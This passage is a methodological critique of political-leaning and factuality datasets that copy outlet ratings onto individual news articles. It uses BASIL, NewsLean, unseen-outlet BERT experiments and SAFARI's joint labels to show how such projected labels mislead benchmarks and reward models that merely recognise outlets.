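The 3.11% disagreement rate is also suspiciously low for labels based on reading the articles. Even if every article shared its outlet's leaning, readers who judged 90% of articles correctly would disagree with the outlet's rating 10% of the time. A rate of 3.11% would require AllSides' readers to be almost infallible and the outlets to be almost uniform.

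Cohen's kappa lets us compare this agreement with that in other labelling work. It corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of Baly and colleagues' articles, 34.6% are left, 28.0% center and 37.4% right. If the outlet labels have the same shares, article and outlet labels would match by chance 33.8% of the time (0.346² + 0.280² + 0.374²). They matched 96.9% of the time, so kappa is (0.969 − 0.338) ÷ (1 − 0.338), or about 0.95.

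People who read political texts rarely agree that well. Two annotators working for Ceron and colleagues read 200 documents and marked whether each supported, opposed or was neutral on eight kinds of policy. Their kappa averaged 0.655 and ranged from 0.887 for environmental protection to 0.483 for restrictive financial policy. Judging a text's stance on a named policy is probably no harder than judging an article's overall leaning, since the annotator knows what to look for.

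The way AllSides chooses articles would be a problem even if its staff had read every one. Its editors want to show readers how the left, center and right see an issue, so they have a reason to pick articles that represent each side. Even if few of those articles differed from their outlet's leaning, we couldn't infer much about the thousands of others those outlets published.

The check on *SAFARI* is less circular, because the two sets of labels come from different raters. But if AllSides' article labels are inherited from outlets, the check only compares how AllSides and MBFC rate the same outlets. It still suggests that the two mostly agree about left and right, which Lin and colleagues' comparison of raters did not test.

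The 500 articles in this check came from 124 outlets, about four from each, and articles from the same outlet would nearly always match or fail together. The margin of error is therefore closer to 4 percentage points than to the 2 that 500 independent observations would give. The check also provides no evidence about whether any article leans the way its outlet does.

### What readers find

A direct test needs people to read articles and judge them one at a time. The BASIL corpus, which Fan and colleagues published in 2019, contains 100 news events, each covered by one article from Fox News, one from the New York Times and one from the Huffington Post. Human annotators judged the leaning of each article. van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, give the counts:

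| Outlet | Right | Center | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| New York Times | 15 | 54 | 31 |
| Huffington Post | 10 | 52 | 38 |
| **All 300 articles** | **75** | **144** | **81** |

Projected labels do badly here. Labelling every Fox article "right" and every article from the other two outlets "left" gives only 119 labels out of 300 (39.7%) that agree with the annotators. The Times counts as "left" because AllSides rates it "Lean Left" and the scale has only three steps. Treating it as a center outlet raises the agreement to 142 (47.3%). Labelling every article "center" would do slightly better than either, with 144 correct (48%).

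Kappa is 0.18 with the Times on the left and 0.21 with it in the center, against 0.95 for the AllSides labels.

An outlet's rating can be wrong about most of its articles and still be a fair summary of the outlet, as these ratings seem to be. Subtracting the share of left articles from the share of right ones gives Fox +38 points, the Times −16 and the Huffington Post −28. This order matches an earlier study by Budak and colleagues, which, according to van den Berg and Markert, found Fox strongly right-leaning, the Times slightly left-leaning and the Huffington Post strongly left-leaning.

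Of the 181 wrong labels in the version with the Times on the left, 144 are left or right labels on articles that the annotators put in the center. The other 37 are on the opposite side from the annotators' label. If a researcher could first remove the center articles, the projected labels would be right much more often, for 119 of the remaining 156 articles (76%).

BASIL also has labels for single sentences, and the outlet's name is a poor guide to them. The annotators marked sentences whose background information could sway a reader for or against someone, and the rate was nearly the same in all three outlets (15.7% of sentences at Fox, 14.9% at the Times and 15.4% at the Huffington Post). The bias could also run against the outlet's leaning. When the Republican Mike Huckabee announced a run for president, the Huffington Post mentioned his record as Arkansas's longest-serving governor, which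 the annotators judged favorable to him.

BASIL is small, and its three outlets can't represent thousands. It also leaves out the effect of story selection, because all three outlets had to cover the same event. A Fox article on a subject that the other two ignored might be more likely to lean right. On the other hand, if the annotators knew which outlet they were reading, that probably pushed their labels towards its reputation and made the match between article and outlet look better than it should. BASIL's figures are therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in *SAFARI* or any other dataset, but they show that the rate can be far higher than 3%.

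Budak and colleagues (2016) used crowdworkers to measure the bias of articles. Baly and colleagues object that the public is not very aware of media bias, the method doesn't scale, the data are not freely available, and a random selection of articles does not guarantee coverage of each topic from every side. The first objection is odd because Baly and colleagues use AllSides, which also relies on ordinary readers in its blind surveys. The last would matter for a training set that needs balanced topics, but a researcher estimating how often articles depart from their outlet's leaning would want a random selection.

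Some articles labeled with their outlet's leaning are not political. Volf and Simko ran a classifier that separates political from non-political texts on their datasets, including a collection of web news with labels projected from AllSides. They had marked this whole collection as political, but the classifier classified only 33% of it as political. They looked at the articles classified as non-political and confirmed that most had nothing to do with politics.

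In one of the datasets that Volf and Simko defend with the 3.11% figure, more than half of the articles may have had a political label but no political content. They removed only the articles that the classifier labeled non-political with high confidence, to avoid losing political ones, so many doubtful articles probably remain.

### Starting from the articles

Some researchers work in the opposite direction and calculate an outlet's leaning from labels on its articles. Ceron and colleagues do this with NewsLean, their name for a dataset that Braghieri and colleagues built for a study of news consumption on social media. It has 4,434 articles from the 94 most-visited US news outlets of 2019.

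Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science read each article and placed it on a scale from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). An undergraduate settled their disagreements. The annotators were told to consider partisan language, political alignment and the issues covered, since some issues get more attention from one side. Ceron and colleagues then counted scores of 1 to 3 as left, 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral and 5 to 7 as right. This gave 1,148 left, 627 right and 2,659 neutral articles (60% of the total).

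Ceron and colleagues ignored articles in the exact middle of the scale and classified outlets with more articles on the left than on the right as left-leaning, and all others as right-leaning. This gave 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones.

These outlet labels are based on articles that people read, but they would be very poor labels for those same articles. The scheme has no neutral outlets, so giving each article its outlet's label would mislabel all 2,659 neutral articles and get at most 1,775 of the 4,434 (40%) right. The scheme also makes the news look more left-leaning than the articles do, since 79% of outlets lean left, compared with 65% of the articles that take a side.

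Ceron and colleagues use the outlet labels to check whether the text that language models learn from contains more news from the left than from the right, rather than copying the labels back to articles. They limit the check to documents that a classifier has already judged to lean left or right. This deals with center articles, the largest source of error in BASIL, before they use the outlet's label.

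Ad Fontes Media's outlet scores are also weighted combinations of article scores, so researchers can use the article scores directly as labels for the articles its analysts have rated.

Newer projects use language models to read articles. The Media Bias Detector, from CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, takes each day's top articles from some of the most popular US news sites and uses GPT-4 to identify each article's topic and classify the tone of every sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Unlike a label projected from the outlet, these measures can differ between two articles from the same outlet. But tone is different from political leaning. A report on an earthquake can be negative without favouring any party, and a positive profile of a senator could come from either side.

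AllSides' own article tool is a limited check on projected labels because AllSides calibrated it to align with its human reviewers and survey participants, who mainly rate outlets. Any agreement between the tool and the outlet ratings might partly reflect that calibration.

### How a perfect reader can lose

These errors are most harmful in a test set. The table below shows four hypothetical models on the 300 BASIL articles, with Fox labelled right and the other two outlets labelled left. The first model gives every article the same label as the annotators did, and the second identifies the article's outlet and ignores everything else.

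| Model | Accuracy against projected labels | Accuracy against annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 39.7% | 100% |
| Recognises only the outlet | 100% | 39.7% |
| Always "left" | 66.7% | 27.0% |
| Always "center" | 0% | 48.0% |

A benchmark with projected labels would rank the perfect reader far below a model that cannot detect political leaning at all, so a developer who chose a model by this benchmark would reject the best one. Even a program that always answers "left" would score higher than the perfect reader, because two of the three outlets have that label.

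Collecting more articles would not help either. With 300,000 articles from the same three outlets in the same proportions, the perfect reader would still score about 40%. The margin of error would shrink, making the wrong ranking look more certain.

This happens because the label errors are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern a model can learn. Random errors, such as those of a tired annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button, are much less harmful. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a test with three categories are wrong at random. A model earns a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong in the same way, which happens in half of the cases where both are wrong. Its expected score is

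score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e ÷ 2

where a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. With e at 10%, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 81.5%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 73%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 8.5, but the better model still wins.

Now suppose that the 10% of wrong labels are all on center articles that were given their outlet's label. A model that recognises every outlet reproduces all of these mistakes, so it scores 100% although it is right about only 90% of the articles. A model that reads carefully and has the same true accuracy, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the outlet, scores 81.5%. The two models are equally accurate, yet their scores differ by 18.5 points, and a model that classified every article correctly would score only 90%.

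A benchmark builder who knows roughly what share of the labels is wrong can subtract it from 100% to estimate the score of a perfect reader. Any model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong labels. For example, the fine-tuned models in *SAFARI* matched about 82% of the projected labels in English. If more than 18% of those labels are wrong, the models must have reproduced some of the errors.

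Even if the errors in BASIL's projected labels were random, a 60% error rate would shrink a true gap of 10 points to about 1. Researchers would struggle to detect a gap that small without a very large test set.

Real label errors are usually partly random and partly systematic. An article may depart from its outlet's leaning for reasons that look random, such as which columnist was free that week. But its wrong label always comes from the outlet, so any model that can identify the outlet has an advantage in predicting that label.

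This also matters more for some outlets than for others. AllSides certifies some outlets as "balanced" and rates all of them "Center". One way to qualify is to give left, center and right perspectives equally. If one of these outlets ran only opinion columns, half from the left and half from the right, "Center" would be a reasonable rating for the outlet, but giving its articles that label would mislabel every one of them.

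A single rating for an opinion page can also mislabel individual columns. AllSides rates the New York Times's opinion page "Left" while noting that conservative writers may appear there. The paper's editorial board counts for about 60% of that rating. A conservative column in the Times will therefore get a left label unless AllSides has rated its writer separately. Dropping opinion pieces would avoid these errors but also remove many of the articles whose leaning is easiest to see.

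### Training on projected labels

Bad labels do less harm in training than in testing, because a model trained on them can still be tested on good ones. The best-known trial of this was SemEval-2019 Task 4, the competition on extremely partisan news, which had 754,000 projected labels and 1,273 hand-made ones. It used part of the hand-labelled set for testing.

Baly and colleagues report that all of the top systems did best when they trained only on the hand-labelled articles, although the competitors had almost 600 projected labels for every hand-made one. They call this an illustration of the dangers of distant supervision.

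That result doesn't prove that projected labels are worthless for training. The hand-labelled training articles probably resembled the test articles in more than the quality of their labels, which would have given them an advantage. The task was also different from sorting articles into left, center and right. An outlet's rating may be an especially bad guide to whether an article is extreme, since even a very partisan site publishes plenty of ordinary news. The systems also date from 2019. A current language model has already been trained on far more political writing before anyone trains it on labels, so it may need fewer of them, good or bad.

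The competition shows that having many labels doesn't reliably make up for systematic errors. If a model trains on thousands of center articles from Fox labeled "right", it learns to treat Fox's way of writing ordinary news as a sign of right-wing politics. Adding more Fox articles only strengthens that association. Adding more outlets could help if they differ in style and subject and the model can't easily tell them apart. Plain reports on court rulings would then appear under all three labels, and the model would be less likely to link such reports to one side.

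Researchers can also reduce the errors before training by filtering out non-political articles, as Volf and Simko did with part of their data, and by dropping wire reports. BASIL suggests that removing center articles would help most, but a person or a model would have to judge whether each article leans at all, which is much of the work that projected labels were supposed to save. Removing them would also leave the classifier with no center articles to learn from, so they would have to come from somewhere else. Taking them from outlets rated "Center" would again mean assuming that each article shares its outlet's leaning.

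People have to read the articles used for testing, but the time required is manageable. At five minutes an article, two readers could label a set the size of NewsLean in about 740 hours between them, plus the time to settle disagreements. A set the size of BASIL would take them 50 hours. A team that can build a benchmark of 100,000 articles can usually spare that time, and a few hundred labels from people who have read the articles would be a better test of whether a model can recognise leaning than 100,000 labels copied from outlets.

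## Testing on outlets the model has not seen

An unseen-outlet test makes it much harder for a model to score well just by recognising outlets. All the test articles come from outlets with no articles in the training data, so the model was never trained on their style paired with a label.

### How a model recognises an outlet

A model can identify an outlet most easily from its name, its reporters' bylines, and boilerplate such as photo credits or invitations to subscribe. Researchers can delete these, but outlets also differ in how they write. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a widely used fake-news corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters and whose fake ones come from other publishers. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored an F1 of 99.4. Removing Reuters's name and duplicate articles lowered the score only to 98.1, and also deleting the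 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 92.6.

The words most predictive of real articles included "said" and the names of weekdays. Those most predictive of fake articles included "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from picture credits. These words reflect how a newsroom writes and what its web pages look like, not whether a story is true.

Baly and colleagues found that outlets can be identified just as easily from political news. They removed author and outlet names from their articles, then trained BERT to predict which of the 73 outlets had published each one. Its accuracy was 80.12%, compared with 10.21% for always predicting the largest outlet. Its macro F1 was lower, at 59.72, so it must have done worse on small outlets.

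A model can score high on political leaning by recognizing the outlet and looking up its rating. Suppose a model names the right outlet for 80.12% of articles. Since 3.11% of articles have a different label from their outlet, it will match about 78% of the article labels this way (0.8012 × 0.9689), plus some more when it confuses two outlets with the same leaning.

### One test set, two training sets

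Baly and colleagues tested two versions of BERT on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, to find out what the model had learned. The dataset contained another 5,470 articles from these outlets. For one version, they mixed those articles into the training data and the validation data, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. For the other, they discarded the 5,470 articles and divided the remaining 61 outlets into 46 for training and 15 for validation.

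| | Test outlets in training | Test outlets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 26,828 | 22,969 |
| Training outlets | 73 | 46 |
| BERT, macro F1 | 80.19 | 35.53 |
| BERT, accuracy | 79.83% | 36.75% |
| LSTM, macro F1 | 65.50 | 31.51 |
| LSTM, accuracy | 66.17% | 32.30% |

BERT's F1 falls by almost 45 points. The important difference is that its training set no longer includes about 365 articles from each test outlet. The test articles are identical, so they can't explain the drop, and a training set that is 14% smaller could hardly explain one so large. Baly and colleagues conclude that the models learn the general characteristics of outlets and then perform poorly on new ones.

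Picking one of three labels at random gives a macro F1 of about 33 at best, so 35.53 is close to guessing. BERT's accuracy is below the majority baseline of 41.67%. A model that labels articles by their resemblance to the training data can easily score this low. If a new left-leaning tabloid writes like a right-leaning one from the training data, the model may get nearly all of the new tabloid's articles wrong.

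The LSTM, an older type of network with about a hundredth as many adjustable numbers as BERT, lost less (34 points). Baly and colleagues mention earlier work on propaganda by Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, who also found that performance dropped more for more powerful models when the sources were new. Verma saw the same pattern with fake news. When the test articles covered different topics and sections from the training articles, the word-based classifier lost 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, lost 12.9. Using a larger model therefore does not solve this problem and may make it worse.

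The test has only 12 outlets, and Baly and colleagues trained each model once. A single outlet can change accuracy by up to 8.3 points, which could explain a gap of five points but not a gap of 45.

### Hiding the outlet from the model

Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop BERT from relying on the outlet. The first is adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that predicts the outlet. BERT turns each article into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and both classifiers work from it. The overall loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

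loss = L(leaning) − λ × L(outlet)

Each L is larger when the corresponding predictions are worse. The minus sign means that BERT's encodings improve both when they help predict leaning and when they make the outlet harder to identify.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Both classifiers make their predictions from the encoding.
2. The training program adjusts each classifier to make it better at its own task.
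3. It then adjusts BERT to help the leaning classifier, but reverses the correction that comes from the outlet classifier, so that BERT's encodings reveal less about the outlet.

The number λ sets how much the outlet matters, and 0 turns the method off. The best value was 0.7, which raised BERT's F1 on unseen outlets from 35.53 to 43.87.

Projected labels limit this method. If nearly every article has its outlet's label, an encoding that reveals "right" also rules out every left and center outlet, so hiding the outlet completely would hide the leaning too. Ideally, the encoding would show that an article comes from a right-leaning outlet without showing which one, but the formula penalises the encoding for revealing either.

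### Learning from triplets

The other remedy, triplet loss, works on three articles at a time. The anchor (a) is any article. The positive (p) has the same leaning but comes from another outlet, and the negative (n) has a different leaning but comes from the anchor's own outlet. All three cover the same topic. The loss is

loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two encodings and ε is a safety margin. Suppose that ε is 1, the positive is 5 units from the anchor, and the negative is 3. The loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so the training program pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. Once the distances are 2 and 4, the formula gives 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which counts as 0, and the program leaves this triplet alone.

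A model that recognises only the outlet does badly on these triplets because it places the anchor close to the negative, which comes from the same outlet. Baly and colleagues trained BERT on 35,017 triplets and then trained it on the labels as usual. On unseen outlets, it reached an F1 of 48.26 and an accuracy of 51.41%, almost ten points above the majority baseline.

The method needs pairs of articles from the same outlet with different labels, and these are scarce. In every such pair, at least one article's label must differ from its outlet's rating. If the 1,080 articles with such labels are spread evenly over the dataset, only about 700 are in the training set, and each appears in an average of roughly 50 triplets. Many are probably columns by writers whom AllSides rates separately. That may be part of why the method works, since columnists tend to state their politics openly. The method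 can't work on a dataset in which every label comes from the outlet, because such a dataset contains no negatives.

### What an outlet's followers reveal

Baly and colleagues then gave the classifier information about each outlet. They collected the Twitter biographies of up to 1,000 followers of each outlet, turned each biography into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists. They also tried each outlet's Wikipedia page. The table shows the results for BERT on the unseen outlets.

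| Information used | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 35.53 | 36.75% | 0.90 |
| Article, adversarial training | 43.87 | 46.22% | 0.59 |
| Article, triplet loss | 48.26 | 51.41% | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia page only | 41.39 | 41.86% | 0.92 |
| Follower biographies only | 60.30 | 62.69% | 0.42 |
| Biographies and article | 60.42 | 63.12% | 0.40 |
| Biographies and article, triplet loss | 64.29 | 72.00% | 0.29 |

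A classifier given only the biographies scores at least 12 points of F1 higher than every model given only the article. Its input is one average biography per outlet, so it must give all 100 of an outlet's test articles the same label.

We would expect this result if the labels come from the outlets, but it would be strange if people had labelled each article by reading it. An outlet's followers are a strong clue to its politics, and the classifier only has to work out the outlet's rating to match the labels on nearly all of its articles. The experiment therefore supports the view that these article labels are a property of the outlet.

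Baly and colleagues instead argue that understanding an article well and knowing a little about its publisher together give a fuller picture of the article's ideology. In their view, plain BERT adds almost nothing to the biographies because it has mostly learned about the source, which the biographies already describe. They say triplet training produces a better representation of the article, which then complements the biographies.

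The last row of the table gives this reading some support, since the text improves accuracy once BERT has trained on triplets. But the gain, from 63.12% to 72.00%, is only about 107 articles, or little more than one outlet's worth.

There is also independent evidence that outlets influence the articles they publish. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, used a language model to score the political slant of more than nine million US newspaper articles. When journalists changed newspapers, the slant of their articles moved 77% of the way from the old paper's average to the new one's. An article's outlet is therefore evidence of its slant, but fairly weak evidence, because outlets explained only about 20% of the variation in slant between articles. Errors in the model's scores may have lowered that share, but projecting an outlet's label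 onto its articles amounts to assuming that the share is 100%.

The biographies may improve the score by providing useful context or mainly by revealing the outlet's rating. Testing the model against labels from readers who did not know the outlet would help decide between these explanations. The biographies should still improve the score if they provide useful context, but most of the improvement should disappear if they mainly reveal the rating.

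### Newer results

The gap between familiar and unseen outlets can be much smaller when the labels do not come from outlets. Boxell and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, to predict whether a Democratic or a Republican politician had tweeted an article, so one outlet can have articles with both labels. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two parties' articles, was 83.1% when they split the data by article and 76.9% when they split it by outlet. They repeated the comparison with five different splits, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.139).

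The gap is 6 points for Boxell and colleagues and 43 points for BERT's accuracy on Baly and colleagues' data, which suggests that projected labels cause much of the larger gap. The comparison is rough because Boxell and colleagues had two labels instead of three and far more articles. Politicians also tend to share friendly outlets, so recognising the outlet would still help the model a little.

RoBERTa does no better than BERT did on Baly and colleagues' corpus. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, Chatterjee and Bauer (2026) used a rebalanced version of the corpus and kept the test outlets out of all their own training. RoBERTa scored a macro F1 of 34.4, and their best variant, which was first trained on about a million other news articles, scored 38.6. Both scores may be slightly too high because Chatterjee and Bauer used the test labels to choose some settings, and they call the results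 exploratory. Their triplets also allow the negative example to come from any outlet, so their experiment does not retest Baly and colleagues' remedy.

Chatterjee and Bauer also counted reversals, in which a model labels a left article as right or a right article as left. In one comparison, extra training on news cut reversals from 42.7% to 21.3% of left and right articles, but F1 rose by only about one point. The model mostly labeled the articles it no longer reversed as "center".

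Volf and Simko got a higher score on this corpus by training on other political datasets. Their largest model, DeBERTa, reached an F1 of 64.3 without training on the corpus, and a later version that did train on it reached 89.0. However, the 64.3 does not measure performance on unseen outlets. Their other news datasets also use AllSides ratings, so the model had probably seen many of the same outlets with the same labels. They also tuned the model to do well on this corpus. Volf and Simko acknowledge that their models may have learned features of outlets.

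General-purpose language models have probably been trained on text from most large news sites, so the idea of an unseen outlet barely applies to them. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the titles and text of 12,000 articles from the same corpus, with equal numbers of each label and a few labelled examples in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a macro F1 of 46.2, followed by GPT-5 with 44.8. Newer models have since replaced both, but the low scores may be due as much to the labels as to the models. The commercial models answered "center" too often according to the corpus's labels, and readers of the BASIL articles also rated many articles from left and right outlets as center.

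Giving a language model the outlet's name would make the test even less informative. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) withheld the name from GPT because the model had probably learned opinions about outlets. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a model judged non-political news videos on YouTube by their titles, which showed no political inclination. When also given the source, the model changed its answers to match the source's ideology. Withholding the name helps, but a model may still recognise the outlet from the text, as BERT did.

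### Checks for a benchmark

Splitting by website is not enough when several websites share an owner, a newsroom or a supply of articles. It is safest to put all of an owner's outlets on the same side of the split. Boxell and colleagues treat city editions, online editions and merged newspapers as one outlet, and try to remove wire reports. If wire reports stay in, the Associated Press report from Panama could be in the training data under the Washington Examiner and in the test data under ABC News.

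Combining datasets can introduce duplicate articles. Volf and Simko found 3,824 apparent matches between Baly and colleagues' corpus and another dataset of only 7,722 articles. They compared titles where they could, and otherwise checked whether 50 characters from the middle of one article appeared in the other. This method is quick, but two different articles that quote the same politician can produce a false match.

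Splitting by date can't replace splitting by outlet. A date split barely affected the performance of Verma's word-based classifier, because publishers' styles changed little over the period.

The choice of test outlets also affects results, so a benchmark needs several splits. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) found that a propaganda classifier did about as well on new sources as on a random split, but had more difficulty with new political orientations. Moving just a few outlets, including Forbes and CBS News, between the training and test sets lowered its performance. With only 12 test outlets, the choice of outlets could easily change which model scores highest.

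Stripping boilerplate is worth doing, but Verma's results show how much information about the outlet remains in the text. A good way to measure this is to train a classifier to predict the outlet from the cleaned text. Benchmark builders should train and test it on different articles from the same outlets, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the outlet with the most articles. They can also replace each predicted outlet with its leaning rating and use that rating as the prediction for the article. If these predictions score as well as the leaning model's on the same articles, the benchmark gives no evidence that the leaning model has learned more than how to identify outlets and their ratings.

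Another check is to compare articles about the same news story, so that a model can't rely on the topic. With a corpus like BASIL, a model could rank a left, a center and a right article about one event, and guessing would give the correct order one time in six. The outlets still need to be new to the model, because their styles differ even when they cover the same story.

Testing on unseen outlets does not correct wrong labels, so a model can still be marked wrong for a correct answer. *FrenchNews-7* (2026), a benchmark for sorting French news by topic, shows how to check for this with little effort. It chose four test outlets before training and had 270 of their articles annotated with the outlet and web address hidden. The new labels matched the publishers' labels for 82.6% of the articles overall, but for only 55% of those on economic news.

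Finally, researchers should report scores for each outlet, because an average can hide differences between them. Chatterjee and Bauer trained models to find sentences with biased wording in BASIL. Their basic version missed about half of these sentences at both Fox News (51.6%) and the New York Times (52.7%). Another version missed 45.4% at Fox and 36.9% at the Times, a much larger improvement for the Times. A comparison of the two outlets using this version would find more bias at the Times partly because the model detects it better there.

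## Labelling articles for factuality

Researchers copy factuality ratings onto articles as well as leaning ratings, but a factuality rating is a worse guide to any one article. An outlet's articles tend to share its leaning because the same editors commission and edit them, whereas its factuality rating is based largely on exceptions. MBFC gives its worst mark for failed fact checks to an outlet with ten in five years. A site that runs 20 stories a day publishes about 36,500 in that time, so ten is 0.03% of its output. The real share of false stories must be higher, because fact-checkers look at only a few, but the rating doesn't show how much higher.

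An article's claims are true or false regardless of which site publishes them, but the projected label on the AP's earthquake report depends on which site carries it.

Factuality is also harder to detect in a text than political leaning. A report that gave an earthquake's magnitude as 7.2 instead of 7.7 would read just like the correct one. A classifier that receives only the article can't check its claims, so it must rely on tone, sourcing habits and house style, which mostly indicate which outlet published it.

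### Comparing outlet ratings with articles

The most direct comparison comes from Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*. They took 1,000 articles from early February 2018, half from outlets NewsGuard rated reliable and half from outlets it rated unreliable, with left and right equally represented in each half. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former fact-checker, judged each article's leaning and whether it was mostly true, mixed or mostly false. Of the 1,000 articles, 706 ended up with both labels.

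Park and colleagues found that outlet ratings are decent stand-ins for an article's leaning, but "almost the same as flipping a coin" for its credibility. Rutgers, where most of them worked, reports 51% agreement on credibility.

That number is easy to misread. Half of the articles came from unreliable outlets by design, so if the students had found every article true, agreement would have been 50%. It does not follow that half of the labels in an ordinary news dataset are wrong. But equal groups allow a useful calculation:

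agreement = ½ × P(false, if the outlet is unreliable) + ½ × P(true, if the outlet is reliable)

Agreement was 51%, so articles from unreliable outlets were only about 2 percentage points more likely to be false than articles from reliable ones. This estimate is rough because 294 articles dropped out and may have done so unevenly. The result for leaning is slightly inflated because it excludes 104 articles that the students judged neutral, and projected leaning labels fail most often on neutral articles.

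In *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19* (2020), Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues found a bigger difference. They rated linked sites using NewsGuard and MBFC, and hand-coded 3,000 posts from the spring of 2020. Of the posts with links to "not credible" sites, 145 (24%) contained a false claim. So did 158 posts in the rest of the sample, which works out to about 7%.

So the ratings do carry information, since false claims were more than three times as common in posts that linked to the worst sites. They still make bad labels. If a researcher marked every post with a "not credible" link as false and every other post as true, about 79% of the labels would be right. Marking all 3,000 posts as true would be right for 90%. (The coders judged posts, which include users' own comments, so the rates for the linked articles could differ.)

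In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection* (2018), Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a classifier on articles labelled according to their outlets' reputations and tested it on articles that fact-checking sites had examined individually. They concluded that an outlet's reputation was not enough to predict whether an article was true.

### Misleading articles from reliable outlets

Projected labels also miss misleading articles from reputable outlets. Allen, Watts and Rand studied 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook during the first three months of the US vaccine rollout. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links received 2.7 billion views, of which low-credibility sites accounted for 5.1% and stories flagged by fact-checkers for 0.3%. One headline from a well-regarded outlet,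 about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

To estimate harm, the researchers showed people 130 headlines, measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated, and extrapolated to the other links. By their estimate, unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines reduced intentions 46 times as much in total as flagged ones. This prediction from headlines does not measure how many people skipped the vaccine, but the gap in views between unflagged and flagged stories is large enough to matter on its own.

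The right label for the story about the doctor isn't obvious. The text acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, while the headline strongly implied that the vaccine was responsible. Someone checking the story sentence by sentence might find nothing false. Using the outlet's good rating would give the same result, and neither method would account for the harm.

An accurate article can still help spread a false belief. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". Suppose that 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated, and that covid kills 2 in 10,000 of them and 10 in 10,000 of the rest. Then 180 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated people die. The headline is true of this city, although vaccinated people there are one-fifth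 as likely to die of covid as unvaccinated people.

Goel and colleagues searched links posted by a panel of 1.6 million US Twitter users for mainstream articles that users often shared alongside stories from sites that regularly publish false content. They then used software to extract "narratives", short statements of who does what to whom, from those sites and from claims that fact-checkers had judged false. The co-shared mainstream articles contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 for other articles from the same outlets.

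These figures include true narratives. One of the most frequent was that Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee. The study is good evidence that people who share unreliable sites select mainstream stories with matching themes. But even a careful factuality label for an article would not capture how readers use the story, because that isn't a property of the text.

### Leaning and factuality in one dataset

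Datasets that take both labels from the same rater have another problem. *SAFARI* has a joint dataset of 96,187 English articles, each labelled with its outlet's leaning and factuality. The last column of the table gives the share of articles with the row's most common grade.

| | Very high | High | Mixed | Low | Very low | Total | Most common grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 26,787 | 2,587 | 0 | 0 | 29,374 | 91.2% |
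| Center | 8,661 | 29,869 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38,530 | 77.5% |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 11,251 | 12,937 | 4,095 | 28,283 | 45.7% |
| **All** | **8,661** | **56,656** | **13,838** | **12,937** | **4,095** | **96,187** | **58.9%** |

Eight of the 15 possible combinations of political leaning and factuality never occur, including right-leaning articles labelled "high" and left-leaning articles labelled "low".

A rule that used only an article's leaning, labelling left and center articles "high" and right articles "low", would get 69,593 factuality labels right (72.4%), compared with 58.9% for labelling every article "high". The best system that Azizov and colleagues trained to predict factuality from the text was 81.9% accurate. The comparison slightly disadvantages that system because it was not given the leaning labels, but much of its accuracy could come from recognising political leaning.

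The overlap is even greater with only two grades. If "mixed" or worse counts as unreliable, 97.3% of the articles in the dataset are either both unreliable and right-leaning or neither. No right-leaning article is rated "high", and every article rated "low" leans right. A model trained on these labels can most easily fit them by treating conservative language as a sign of falsehood. A company that used such a model to filter news would suppress accurate conservative reporting and let through false stories from the left, yet the model would score well on the benchmark.

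For predicting both labels at once, Azizov and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.5% and an F1 of 83.81. A program that was given the leaning and guessed the factuality as above would have an accuracy of 72.4% and a weighted F1 of about 62, so the trained system looks clearly better on either measure.

The reported figures are inconsistent. Azizov and colleagues say they use weighted averages, and weighted recall always equals accuracy, but their recall is 80.97 and their accuracy is 83.50. Their F1 is also higher than both precision (83.29) and recall, which is impossible if all three use the same kind of average. If the reported accuracy is instead the average of separate accuracies for the two labels, the program that is given the leaning would score 86.2% and beat the trained system. We therefore can't tell from the joint score how much the system learned about factuality.

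### Conduct, rubric or selection

Azizov and colleagues say that the missing combinations are uncommon in MBFC's data and that their absence fits its guidelines. The combinations may be uncommon, but it is hard to believe that MBFC's data has none. Of the 1,758 low-credibility outlets in MBFC that lean to one side, 527 (30%) lean left. Low credibility is not quite the same as low factuality, but some of those 527 outlets must also have a low factuality grade.

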